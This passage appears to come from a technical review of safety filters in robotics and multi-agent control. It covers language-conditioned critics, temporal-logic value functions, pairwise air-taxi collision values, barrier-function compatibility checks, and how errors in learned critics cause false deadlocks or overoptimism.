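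The filter can also use such a critic for the diagnosis just described, by querying it with each hazard alone and then with all of them. Adding a hazard to the list can never raise the true score. A neural network's estimate can still rise, and when it does, at least one of the two scores is wrong.

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) built a filter of this kind for a simulated robot arm. It takes its constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". They trained two versions. One receives the simulator's state: 23 numbers for the arm, 7 for the position and orientation of each of three objects, and 3 that mark which objects to avoid. The other receives images from an external camera and a wrist camera, the sentence, and 8 numbers describing the gripper. The vision-language part of π0.5, a pretrained robot-control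 model, turns these inputs into 968 vectors of 2,048 numbers each, and the critic receives their average.

Both versions are trained with the discounted equation, with $\gamma$ rising from 0.5 to 0.99, and each has a backup actor. In the two collision tasks, the margin is the smallest distance from the arm, or anything it holds, to any object named in the sentence, minus a small allowance. When the sentence names two objects, this margin is the joint margin of the two hazards. Training one filter took three to five days on one GPU.

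The camera version also needed the simulator for its margins. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on judging whether an image showed a violation, and the most accurate overall detected only 56% of violations. A user can therefore write any sentence, but the critic can only learn hazards for which somebody can compute a margin.

### One shared critic against several specialists

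In one collision task the arm carries a block to a goal, and in the other it wipes dirt off a table. Each scene contains a milk box, a wine bottle and a book, with one or two of them designated as obstacles in each episode. Tabbara and colleagues compared the shared critic with three specialists, each trained on one object. They ran every filter on the same 50 scenes per task.

| | Carrying: collisions | Carrying: success | Wiping: collisions | Wiping: dirt removed |
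|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| Specialists, simulator state | 48% | 62% | 18% | 15% |
| Shared critic, simulator state | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |
| Specialists, camera images | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| Shared critic, camera images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |

Every filter reduced collisions, but none came close to eliminating them. Each episode counts for two percentage points, so in carrying with simulator state, the shared critic had only one fewer collision than the specialists, 23 against 24. With camera images it had five fewer, but two equally good filters would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. Only the gap in wiping with simulator state is too large to attribute to the choice of scenes. The specialists collided 9 times there and the shared critic 24 times. Even that gap could reflect one poor training run, since the listed settings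 include only one training seed. In carrying with simulator state, the shared filter overrode the robot's action half as often as the specialists, in 9% of time steps against 18%, with about the same number of collisions.

These figures are weak evidence about conflicts between hazards, because they pool episodes with one obstacle and episodes with two. With one obstacle there is nothing to combine, so those episodes simply compare a network trained on one object with a network trained on three.

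The rule for combining the specialists was also weak. Each active specialist checks the action that the robot's controller proposes. If several reject it, the filter executes the replacement from the specialist with the lowest score, and the other specialists do not check that replacement. In the example of the car between the obstacle and the truck, only the front critic rejects accelerating. Under this rule the front filter would brake, an action that the rear critic scores at −0.3. A search for an action that every active specialist accepts would have been a stronger baseline, and scenes with two obstacles close together would have been the right ones to test it on.

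Tabbara and colleagues watched recordings of failed episodes. When two designated obstacles stood close together, the filter often struggled to find a safe action, and steering away from one obstacle could drive the arm into the other. They don't attribute this to either type of filter. In some of these episodes there may have been no safe action, while in others the filter may have missed one because, in both collision tasks, it tried only 100 random variations of the proposed action before using the learned fallback.

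It is easier to judge whether the shared critic responds to the sentence at all. In scenes with one named and one unnamed object, the controller drove the arm towards the named object in the first run and towards the unnamed one in the second. In the carrying task, the arm touched the unnamed object in 74% of runs and the named one in 26%, so the filter was not simply avoiding everything. In the wiping task, the figures were 56% and 38%. With objects absent from training, the figures for carrying were closer, at 60% and 52%.

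### A picture as the constraint

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the hazard with a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as sweets lying in the wrong part of a table. A learned model of the scene encodes the picture and the current camera image, and the margin is the negative of the similarity between the two encodings. During training, the program uses random images from its own data as constraints. The similarity always lies between −1 and 1, which removes the problem of different units.

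In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy kept the car out of the forbidden region in 92% of runs that started from safe states, about the same as the 91% for a filter trained on one fixed region. On a real robot arm sweeping objects, Agrawal and colleagues compared their filter with three fixed filters, each for a different region. When they supplied a picture of a place between two of the regions, their filter detected the danger and none of the fixed ones did. They claim this flexibility only for images in the scene model's training data.

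The critic takes one picture at a time, so a user with two forbidden outcomes would have to query it twice and take the smaller score. The two scores could again be based on different continuations, as at the fork. Conditioning a critic on the constraint solves the combination problem only if a single input can describe all the active hazards, as the sentences used by Tabbara and colleagues can.

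### Specifications with several clauses

In the third task of Tabbara and colleagues, the arm stacks coloured blocks in a given order. The sentence names only the next block, and the simulator changes it once that block is in place, so each score covers only one stage. With four blocks and simulator state, the arm under the shared filter picked the correct blocks in 94% of episodes but completed the stack in only 14%. Most failures in the stacking tasks occurred because the filter had moved the gripper into a pose from which it could no longer grasp the block properly. A critic that also accounted for the remaining work might have scored such poses low.

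Temporal logic expresses requirements of this kind with clauses such as "always $q$", "eventually $r$" and "$q$ until $r$", and gives a numerical score for how well a trajectory satisfies them. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of two scores. *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control* (Sharpless, So and colleagues, 2026) points out that taking the minimum of the clauses' scores is exact for a single trajectory, but the minimum of their best achievable scores is only an upper bound on the best achievable score for all the clauses together, just as it is for separate critics.

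If every clause is an "always" clause, the joint critic is enough. "Always avoid the tree" and "always avoid the flood" merge into "always avoid both", whose margin at each moment is the smaller of the two. Goals do not merge in this way, because the agent can reach them at different times. Suppose a rover has fuel for 5 kilometres, with one sample site 3 kilometres to the west and another 3 kilometres to the east. Let each goal's margin be +1 at its site and −1 elsewhere. The rover can reach either site, so both values are +1. Their minimum is therefore also +1, even though visiting both sites takes 9 kilometres. Training a critic on the smaller of the two goal margins at each moment doesn't help either, because the rover is never at both sites at once, so that critic would score the task −1 even with unlimited fuel.

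The correct method, which Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, prove for two goals, is to count reaching one goal only as far as the agent can still reach the other from there. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ as the goal margins and $V_1$ and $V_2$ as the values for each goal alone, the program trains a third value on the target

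$$\tilde r(s)=\max\{\,\min(r_1(s),V_2(s)),\ \min(r_2(s),V_1(s))\,\}.$$

The rover would arrive at the western site with fuel for 2 kilometres, but the other site is 6 kilometres away. There $r_1=+1$ but $V_2=-1$, so the target is −1. The same holds in the east, so the value for the whole task is −1. With fuel for 9 kilometres, $V_2$ at the western site would be +1 and the task would be feasible. A goal combined with a permanent hazard needs a similar correction. Its target is $\min(r(s),V_A(s))$, where $V_A$ is the safety value for the hazard, so a goal state from which a crash is unavoidable doesn't count as a success.

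The construction repeats with more goals. Sharpless and colleagues prove that the value for $N$ "until" clauses depends on the values for every smaller set of them, so there are $2^N-1$ values in all, or 7 for three clauses and 1,023 for ten. Adding hazards takes much less computation, because any number of "always" clauses share one margin. To limit the computation for the goals, Sharpless and colleagues train a single network for all the values.

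Goals also require memory. At a point between the two sample sites, the right direction depends on which site the rover has already visited, but a policy that depends only on its position would always turn the same way. Even an exact value function does not guarantee that the agent ever finishes. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two states, 0 and 1. The agent can move to either state at each step and must eventually reach state 1. Staying in state 0 for one more step never makes the goal unreachable, so it always receives the top score, and an agent that picks a top-scoring action may stay there forever.

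A filter built on such a value has the same weakness. It lets an action through if the agent can still satisfy the specification afterwards, so the task policy can postpone a goal indefinitely. A proof by So and colleagues shows that the filtered agent will satisfy the specification if every "until" clause has a deadline, counting "eventually" as a form of "until".

So and colleagues tested the filter in a grid world where two agents must stay exactly two cells apart while they complete a list of errands. One agent's own policy was to fetch coffee or tea instead. With a filter for the safety clause alone, the agents stayed safe but blocked each other and never finished. The researchers report that with a filter for the full specification, the agents satisfied it, although several of its clauses had no deadline and so fell outside the guarantee. They computed these values for both agents jointly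 on a small grid, so learning errors did not affect the result.

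## Keeping away from states where hazards conflict

A joint critic has to learn from states in which the hazards interact. When the hazards are other vehicles, there are soon too many possible combinations to learn from. A designer can instead keep a separate value for each hazard and steer the agent away from states where those values might conflict. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety*, do this for drones and air taxis. They compute the values from known equations of motion rather than learning them, so their results give little evidence of how well the method would work when critics make errors.

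### Two values for each pair of aircraft

Each hazard here is coming too close to one neighbour. The margin is the distance $d_{ij}$ between aircraft $i$ and neighbour $j$, minus the required separation $r$. Choi and colleagues compute two values for each pair:

$$V^{\text{co}}_{ij}(s)=\max_{a_i,\,a_j}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ d_{ij}(t)-r,\qquad V^{\text{worst}}_{ij}(s)=\min_{a_j}\max_{a_i}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ d_{ij}(t)-r.$$

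In these formulas $a_i$ and $a_j$ are sequences of actions, and in the second formula the aircraft take turns choosing actions at each step. The cooperative value $V^{\text{co}}$ is positive if the aircraft can stay apart by working together. The worst-case value $V^{\text{worst}}$ is positive only if aircraft $i$ can keep clear even when $j$ is trying to hit it, so it never exceeds $V^{\text{co}}$.

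An air taxi in this model has a position, a heading and a speed. Only relative position and relative heading matter, so five variables describe a pair. Computing the cooperative value for a pair took less than an hour on one GPU, but three aircraft would need nine variables, which is too many for a grid.

One of their simulations shows how pairwise values can fail. Aircraft 1 flies east at 110 knots. Aircraft 2, flying at the same speed, is 1.3 kilometres ahead and slightly to the left, and is about to cross its path. Aircraft 3 is also 1.3 kilometres ahead, but further to the right, and flies west at 60 knots. None of them can stop, and none can turn faster than about 6 degrees per second. The cooperative value is positive for all three pairs, and the filters keep the first two aircraft apart when the third is absent. When it is present, the separation falls below the required distance even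 though all three try to avoid each other.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to a leaky corner, where each hazard can be avoided alone but not all of them together. That is plausible, but the simulation shows only that these filters failed. A jointly planned manoeuvre might still have saved the aircraft. Proving that they were trapped would require computing the value for all three together.

### At most one neighbour in the worst-case zone

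Call the states with $V^{\text{worst}}_{ij}<0$ the worst-case zone. Choi and colleagues prove that aircraft $i$ can avoid all its neighbours forever if two conditions hold:

1. The cooperative value is at least 0 for every neighbour.
2. At most one neighbour is inside the worst-case zone.

In the proof, the one neighbour inside the zone coordinates with aircraft $i$, which is possible because their cooperative value is not negative. Every other neighbour keeps clear of aircraft $i$ whatever aircraft $i$ does, so aircraft $i$ has only one hazard to respond to and its constraints can't conflict.

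The published definition and the proof do not quite match. In the definition, aircraft $i$ escapes from a hostile neighbour, whereas in the proof the neighbour must escape from aircraft $i$ while $i$ is responding to another hazard. The difference matters for the car with an obstacle and a truck closing in from opposite ends. With gaps of 0.8 metres, the car can outrun either one alone, so both worst-case values are positive from the car's side and both conditions hold, yet the car is trapped. From the neighbours' side, neither the obstacle nor the truck can keep clear of a car that drives at it, so both would count as inside the zone. The proposition therefore needs the worst-case value from the neighbour's side.

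Evaluating both values for every pair takes a lot of computation, so Choi and colleagues replace the second condition with a distance. The conflict range is the smallest distance beyond which no neighbour can be in the worst-case zone:

$$r_{\text{conflict}}=\min\{\,\rho:\ V^{\text{worst}}_{ij}(s)\ge 0\ \text{whenever}\ d_{ij}\ge\rho\,\}.$$

At most one neighbour may then be closer than $r_{\text{conflict}}$. This rule is stricter than the original condition, because a close neighbour may pose no threat. If all the vehicles are identical, the rule also removes the mismatch, since the definition covers every relative state, including those with the roles swapped. The rule is usable only if an aircraft can observe its neighbours from further away than the conflict range.

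The conflict range is 4,600 feet for air taxis, which must stay 2,200 feet apart. For small drones, which must stay 0.5 metres apart, Choi and colleagues list a range of 1 metre, which seems too short. Two drones 1 metre apart and flying head-on, each at its top speed of 1 metre per second, would be less than 0.2 metres apart half a second later, however hard they braked and swerved. The listed range can only be right for slower encounters. The filter doesn't use the conflict range, so this affects only the training described below.

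Choi and colleagues note that their guarantee covers conflicts among the constraints of aircraft $i$, but its neighbours also have to avoid each other. A neighbour might have to turn left to avoid aircraft $i$ and right to avoid a fourth aircraft. Ruling this out would require analysing every combination of interactions, which they describe as an open problem, so their formal guarantees cover only pairs.

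### Filtering the most urgent pair

During flight, the filter uses only the cooperative value. It changes the proposed actions of both aircraft in a pair as little as possible, subject to

$$\dot V^{\text{co}}_{ij}\ \ge\ -\gamma\,V^{\text{co}}_{ij},$$

where the dot means the rate of change and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The value may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the value does. Both aircraft solve the same problem and each carries out its own half of the solution.

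When several neighbours are in view, the filter applies this condition only to the most urgent one, meaning the neighbour with the lowest cooperative value. It avoids conflicting constraints by ignoring the other neighbours. Two agents also may not be each other's most urgent neighbour. If A's most urgent neighbour is B, but B's is C, then B carries out the manoeuvre it has worked out with C, and A can't count on B to do its half of the manoeuvre between A and B.

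The task policy therefore has to learn to keep out of crowds. Choi and colleagues train it without a filter for the first half of training, so that it first learns to reach its waypoints. They then switch on the filter and raise the required separation gradually from zero. When two or more neighbours are within the conflict range, the policy also pays a penalty of

$$\sum_{j:\,d_{ij}<r_{\text{conflict}}}(r_{\text{conflict}}-d_{ij})\ \max\{0,\,-p_{ij}\cdot v_{ij}\},$$

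where $p_{ij}$ and $v_{ij}$ are the neighbour's relative position and velocity. The second factor is the distance multiplied by the closing speed, and it is zero for a neighbour that is moving away. Take a conflict range of 1 metre and two drones approaching head-on at 0.5 metres per second, one at 0.8 metres and the other at 0.6. The first contributes $0.2\times 0.4=0.08$ and the second $0.4\times 0.3=0.12$, so the penalty is 0.20. If the first drone leaves the range, the whole penalty disappears, because a single close neighbour cannot create a conflict.

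### Tests with drones and air taxis

Choi and colleagues trained their policy with four drones and tested it with eight, which started in two parallel lines and had to reach goals arranged in random order. In 25 simulated runs, no two drones came closer than the required separation. Of the two baselines, DG-PPO, a learning method that needs no model of the dynamics, had near collisions in 9.1% of the recorded data, and a filter with hand-designed barrier functions had them in 8.8%. With only four drones, all three methods had almost no near collisions.

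This is a good result for the whole system, but the comparison gives it an advantage over DG-PPO, which had to learn its barrier function from experience. After 25 clean runs, the true rate of runs with a near collision could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. It is also unclear how much the learned avoidance of crowds contributed, because in a separate comparison of nine training variants, all flying with the filter, none violated the required separation unless the drones started too close together.

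That comparison does measure how often several neighbours were within the conflict range. With six drones, the rate was 21.9% for a policy trained without the filter or any penalty, 16.9% with the filter alone, and 15.1% with the filter and the conflict penalty. With four drones, the conflict penalty made almost no difference (5.3% without it and 5.4% with it). Penalising the policy whenever the filter intervened reduced the six-drone rate to 6.9%, but the drones reached an average of 1.74 of their three waypoints, compared with 2.42 under the conflict penalty.

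The air-taxi simulations used routes around San Francisco Bay at peak traffic, with 25 runs per method. In one scenario, eight aircraft merge into a single corridor, and in the other, 16 aircraft fly along two crossing corridors. A "conflict" in the table means that several neighbours were within the conflict range at once, whether or not their constraints conflicted.

| Scenario and training | Mean travel time | Near collisions | Conflicts |
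|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, safety-blind | 675.6 s | 0.055% | 2.4% |
| Merge, filter only | 617.9 s | 0.042% | 5.5% |
| Merge, filter and penalty | 450.5 s | 0.021% | 3.2% |
| Intersection, safety-blind | 987.4 s | 0.058% | 2.1% |
| Intersection, filter only | 780.5 s | 0.129% | 3.8% |
| Intersection, filter and penalty | 660.8 s | 0.056% | 1.6% |

The full method had the shortest travel times in both scenarios. In the merge, it also more than halved near collisions compared with safety-blind training, but its conflict rate was higher, at 3.2% versus 2.4%. At the intersection, near collisions were nearly equal, at 0.056% and 0.058%. The filter without the penalty did worse there than safety-blind training on both safety measures, so training with a filter doesn't by itself teach aircraft to avoid crowded areas.

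The percentages may understate the benefit, because slower flights spread the same amount of conflict over more time. If the recordings end when the aircraft arrive, 3.2% of 450.5 seconds is about 14 seconds of conflict per trip, against 16 seconds for safety-blind training. By the same calculation, time spent in near collisions at the intersection falls by about a third. The method reduces conflicts but doesn't eliminate them, as aircraft still came too close in both scenarios.

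### Certifying compatibility before deployment

If the designer knows the dynamics, it is sometimes possible to prove in advance that the constraints never conflict. The methods below need control-affine dynamics, which means that the state changes at a rate $f(x)+g(x)u$, a part that doesn't depend on the control input $u$ plus a part proportional to it. Each barrier function then gives a condition of the form

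$$G_i(x)\,u+b_i(x)\ \ge\ 0.$$

In a fixed state, this condition is linear in $u$, so a straight boundary separates the permitted inputs from the forbidden ones. The constraints are compatible in that state if at least one input within the actuator limits is on the permitted side of every boundary.

*Structure, Feasibility, and Explicit Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly which states of a linear system are compatible for several kinds of constraint. If all the constraints act along one direction of the input, each sets either a lower or an upper limit on a single number. They are compatible if the highest lower limit does not exceed the lowest upper limit and the range between them overlaps what the actuators can deliver. For example, the sliding point that must stay within one unit of the origin might have a position of 0.9 and a speed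 of 1. If both adjustable gains are 1, the barrier conditions require an acceleration between −3.9 and −1.9. The two position limits are compatible with each other, but the brakes can deliver only −1.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves that the barrier functions are compatible when a nonlinear system has an independent control for each bounded quantity, but it assumes unlimited inputs. With real actuators, satisfying independent constraints can still require more input than the machine can deliver.

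Checking individual states leaves open what happens between them. Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, give an example with one state variable $x$ between 0 and 3 and one input $u$ between 0 and 10. The two conditions are

$$u\ \le\ \frac{10-x}{(x-4)^2},\qquad u\ \ge\ x.$$

At $x=0$, any input up to 0.625 satisfies both conditions, and at $x=3$, any input from 3 to 7 does. Halfway between, at $x=1.5$, no input satisfies both, because the first condition allows at most 1.36 and the second requires at least 1.5.

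They then prove conditions under which this cannot happen. Suppose the effect of the input, $G$, is the same throughout a region, and each $b_i$ is concave, meaning that its value at a weighted average of states is at least the weighted average of its values at those states. If every corner of the region has a permitted input, then at any state in between, the corresponding weighted average of the corner inputs is also permitted, so a designer only has to check the corners. In another of their examples, a building has three heated rooms, each of which must stay between 25 and 30°C, and setting all three heater valves to a constant 0.78 satisfies all six constraints throughout that range. The tests are sufficient but not necessary, so a failed test does not prove that the constraints conflict.

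Another option is to divide the state space into cells and keep refining them until it is clear whether the constraints are compatible in each one. *Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) presents such an algorithm and proves that it gives an exact answer if it terminates, and that it always terminates when the constraints are compatible with some margin. However, the number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables.

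A yes-or-no answer also doesn't reveal how close the system is to a conflict. Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute a number they call the feasibility reserve. They define it as a minimum over weighted combinations of the constraints, but by the minimax theorem it is equal to

$$M(x)=\max_u\ \min_i\ [\,G_i(x)\,u+b_i(x)\,],$$

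the best that any input can do on its worst constraint. A compatible input exists exactly when $M(x)\ge 0$.

Their analysis also identifies the cause of a conflict. If one constraint requires an acceleration of at least 1 and another requires at most −1, a stronger engine won't help, because no acceleration can satisfy both. They prove that the worst conflict can always be traced to a group with at most one more constraint than there are control inputs, however many constraints the filter has. For a car whose only control input is acceleration, two constraints are enough to explain the worst conflict.

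In simulations with several robots, Sah and Keshavan divided responsibility for each shared constraint to maximise the smallest reserve of any robot. Infeasible control steps fell from about 50% to 6.2%, and runs with a safety violation fell from 118 to 24 out of 160. The reserve applies only to the present moment, so a robot with a positive reserve may still be heading for a conflict.

### Monitoring the room left for control

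A filter could also track how much choice it has left and act before this runs out. Parwana, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Space Monitoring for Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, measure the volume $\mathcal V$ of the set of inputs that satisfy every constraint. With two inputs, such as acceleration and turning rate, this is an area. They then treat the volume like a safety margin and require

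$$\dot{\mathcal V}\ \ge\ -\alpha\,\mathcal V.$$

With $\alpha=1$ per second, the volume can shrink by at most 63% each second, so it never reaches zero as long as the controller can keep satisfying the condition.

It is difficult to guarantee that the constraints will stay compatible. Parwana and colleagues prove that they do if the system starts in a set of states where the actions satisfying every constraint have enough volume, and a valid barrier function keeps it there. The volume itself may not be a valid barrier function. For a car moving at constant speed among three obstacles, they computed a valid barrier function on a grid and found states where the volume was positive but they could not guarantee that it would stay positive. Similarly, on the road to the fork, a positive volume now does not guarantee a positive volume later.

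For more complex systems, Parwana and colleagues use the volume directly, without proving that it is valid. The volume condition adds a constraint that may conflict with the original ones, so the controller is allowed to violate it for a penalty. They acknowledge that this removes the guarantee.

In simulations lasting up to 7 seconds, a robot had to cross an area with moving people and prohibited zones. Across a wide range of starting states and controller settings, an ordinary filter ran out of permitted inputs after 1.64 seconds on average. Volume monitoring raised the average to 4.74 seconds with $\alpha=0.8$ and to 3.65 seconds with $\alpha=2$. Monitoring therefore delayed the conflict but often didn't prevent it.

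The volume of the permitted set is also hard to estimate. Random sampling gave the most accurate values, but they were too noisy for estimating how the volume changes with the state. Parwana and colleagues therefore fitted the largest circle or ellipse inside the set. The circle is faster to compute than the ellipse but can greatly underestimate the volume of a long, narrow set. *Robust Safety Critical Control Under Multiple State and Input Constraints* (2025) extends the method to systems with disturbances, where a cautious bound on the estimation error can shrink the permitted set to nothing.

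### What learned critics could measure instead

Learned critics come without $f$ and $g$, but they can supply a similar reserve. None of the studies in this section tests one, so the following is inference. The natural candidate is the best worst-case score over actions, measured from the thresholds:

$$R(s)=\max_a\ \min_i\ [\,Q_i(s,a)-\varepsilon_i\,].$$

The allowed set is non-empty exactly when $R(s)\ge 0$. The equivalent of the volume would be the proportion of randomly sampled actions that pass every critic.

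A designer could use a low reserve as a training penalty, much as Choi and colleagues use the conflict range. But the reserve may drop too late to serve as a warning during operation. With thresholds of 0, it is +1 on the approach to the fork and −1 at the fork.

To get an earlier warning, the designer could treat the reserve as a safety margin and train another critic on it. With exact critics, deterministic motion, thresholds of 0 and no discounting, this would reproduce the joint value. The reserve always lies between two known quantities:

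$$V_J(s)\ \le\ R(s)\ \le\ \min_i h_i(s).$$

By the right-hand inequality, the lowest reserve along any path is no higher than the lowest joint margin, so the new critic's value can't exceed $V_J(s)$. Under the best joint policy, $V_J$ never falls below its starting value $V_J(s)$, so by the left-hand inequality the reserve never falls below $V_J(s)$ either. The new critic's value therefore equals $V_J(s)$.

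This would still require training a joint critic, but it might need less data. The ordinary joint critic learns about the fork from journeys that end in the flood or at the tree. The new one would only need journeys as far as the fork, where the separate critics already conflict. It would also reproduce the separate critics' errors. If one critic wrongly rejected the left road at a harmless fork, the reserve there would be negative, and training would spread the false alarm back to the roads leading to it.

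## When an empty allowed set is an artefact of error

One wrong score can empty the allowed set, for instance when a critic rejects the only safe road at a fork. Critics also accept unsafe actions by mistake, so it matters whether each source of error biases the scores toward rejection or acceptance.

### Errors that come from training

A neural network gives similar scores to inputs that it represents similarly. If its representations don't separate some safe transitions from some unsafe ones, the score that minimises squared error for that group is the average of their targets. With targets of +1 and −1, the average stays positive until half of the group is unsafe. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin of +1 for a safe state and −25 for a violation. With those values as targets,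 one unsafe transition grouped with 25 safe ones brings the average down to zero.

Errors also spread because the target for one state includes the critic's own estimate for the next. Chen and colleagues reduce this by following a recorded trajectory for a random number of steps, averaging 100 before a cap is applied, and taking the worst margin along it. They include the critic's estimate for the final state only some of the time, and less often for longer stretches. They report more accurate safe-set boundaries on humanoid robots than with one-step targets. Their method evaluates a fixed policy, so it would suit critics that share a fallback policy.

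Missing data can hide states from which failure is unavoidable. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe robot data in which a person stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded states look safe, although the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle. A critic trained on such data tends to accept these states.

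The training data may also lack some actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a critic often learns from the actions of a safety policy but must later judge those of a task policy. If the safety policy never grasps a bag and the task policy drags one along a table, the critic's scores for dragging are extrapolated and may be too high or too low.

Some designers make their critics pessimistic on purpose. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) raises the predicted cost of unsafe and unfamiliar actions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) counts a transition as a failure if the prediction from its world model, a learned simulator, is too uncertain. In a state where every action leads somewhere unfamiliar, such a filter may reject all the actions even if they are all safe. It may be sensible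 for the agent to stop there, but the empty allowed set is not evidence that it has no safe action.

Keswani and colleagues also train two critics for the same hazard and use the more pessimistic score. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) instead uses the more optimistic (lower) of two cost estimates in its training targets, to prevent overestimation. If the two critics' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2, using the lower safety score shifts the estimate down by 0.11 on average, and using the higher one shifts it up by the same amount.

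Finally, the training target uses the score of the best next action, which the program may not find. If the backup actor proposes a worse action, the target is too low, and later updates spread the error to earlier states. Keswani and colleagues consider only actions like those in their dataset, because a search over all actions would favour untested ones whose scores are too high. They estimate the best score with an expectile, an average that gives extra weight to errors on one side.

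Suppose one kind of action in a state scores +1, all others score −1, and scores above the estimate get nine times the weight of scores below it. If half the recorded actions are the kind that scores +1, the state's estimated value is +0.8. The estimate falls to 0 if the share is one in ten, and to −0.36 if it is one in twenty. In the last case, the critic classifies the state as infeasible even though a safe action exists, only because that action is rare in the data.

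A simple check can catch some of these mistakes. Keswani and colleagues train a separate network to estimate a state's value, which should equal the highest score of any action in that state. They leave a transition out of policy training if this network rates the state as unsafe but the critic rates the recorded action as safe, because the two estimates contradict each other. A filter could apply the same check before it reports a deadlock.

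### Discounting

The usual discount biases scores in a known direction. For example, a path whose margin is +1 for ten steps and −1 afterwards has a discounted value of $1-2\gamma^{10}$.

| Margin along the path | True value | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for ten steps, then −1 | −1 | +0.30 | −0.81 |
| +0.3 forever | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, a threshold of 0 misses the coming violation. A threshold of 0.35 catches it, but also rejects the second path, which is safe forever.

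The discounted value is never lower than the true one, because each update mixes the present margin with the smaller of that margin and the next value, and the result can't be lower than that smaller number. A critic that solves the discounted equation exactly therefore never rejects a safe action at a threshold of 0. False alarms begin when the designer raises the threshold to catch the violations that discounting hides.

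The margin of −25 can also catch them. At $\gamma=0.99$, a violation worth −1 disappears from the score when it is 69 steps away, as it is at the fork. A violation worth −25 still affects the score until it is 325 steps away, but using this margin causes the extra false alarms among lookalikes. Zhang and colleagues call a passing score from their discounted critic a practical estimate of safety, not a formal certificate.

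Another kind of discount gets the sign right and causes a different problem. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the equation, which with positive meaning safe is

$$V(s)=\min\{\,h(s),\ \gamma\max_a V(s')\,\}.$$

Discounting multiplies a margin $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$. A margin of −1 ten steps ahead becomes −0.35 at $\gamma=0.9$ and −0.90 at $\gamma=0.99$, both correctly negative. But a margin of +0.3 in the distant future also shrinks towards zero, so every state that can stay safe forever has a value of exactly 0. Any positive threshold would then empty the allowed set everywhere. At a threshold of 0, a small negative error would do the same.

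A finite horizon avoids this. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) offers the same discount as an option over a limited number of steps. Over 50 steps at $\gamma=0.99$, a constant margin of +0.3 gives a value of +0.18. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) constructs a discounted update for a related value function. In the paper's experiments, the resulting zero boundary agrees with that of the undiscounted solution.

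Discounting can also cause false alarms directly when the agent has to reach something, such as a safe place to stop. Hsu and colleagues prove that their discounted method always underestimates the set of states from which the agent can reach a target safely, and that the estimate grows towards the true set as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The discount can be read as a chance that the episode ends early, and ending before arrival counts as a failure, so discounting lowers the value of a safe route. With −1 outside the target and +1 inside it, a safe route of ten steps has value $2\gamma^{10}-1$, which is −0.30 at $\gamma=0.9$ and +0.81 at $\gamma=0.99$.

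### How false alarms add up

Every critic must approve an action, so each additional critic adds another chance of a false rejection. Suppose each of five critics wrongly rejects a safe action 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one rejects it $1-0.95^5\approx 23\%$ of the time.

The critics' errors are unlikely to be independent, since the critics may share training data or a camera. The combined error rate is still 5% if all five wrongly reject the same actions, for example because they receive the same blurred images, and rises to 25% if no two ever wrongly reject the same action.

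A deadlock occurs only when the filter rejects every action, so its likelihood also depends on how each critic's errors are correlated across actions. Suppose a state has three safe actions. If errors are independent across both actions and critics, the filter rejects all three $0.23^3\approx 1.2\%$ of the time. If a critic that misjudges one action in a state misjudges all three, the rate is 23%. So although false deadlocks are rarer when critics share the same mistakes, they are more common when a critic makes the same mistake about every action. Neural networks tend to make similar errors on similar actions, so 1.2% is probably too low.

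At a false deadlock rate of 1.2% per step, a filter that runs 20 times a second would report at least one false deadlock in about 69% of five-second periods if the errors were independent from step to step. In practice successive images are nearly identical, so the false deadlocks would be fewer but last longer.

### Why searching makes unsafe states look feasible

Taking a maximum has the opposite effect. Suppose ten actions all have a true score of −0.3, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimated scores then averages about +0.01, because it belongs to the action whose score is most overestimated. During training, that inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous state, so the bias can grow from state to state until the present margin caps it.

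*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes the same effect in critics that predict total future cost. According to the paper, searching for the lowest-cost action makes the critic underestimate costs, and the policy then selects the actions whose costs are underestimated. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured the bias in a standard algorithm by running its policy for 100 episodes and averaging the costs. The critic had severely underestimated these costs, and the policy satisfied its constraint poorly.

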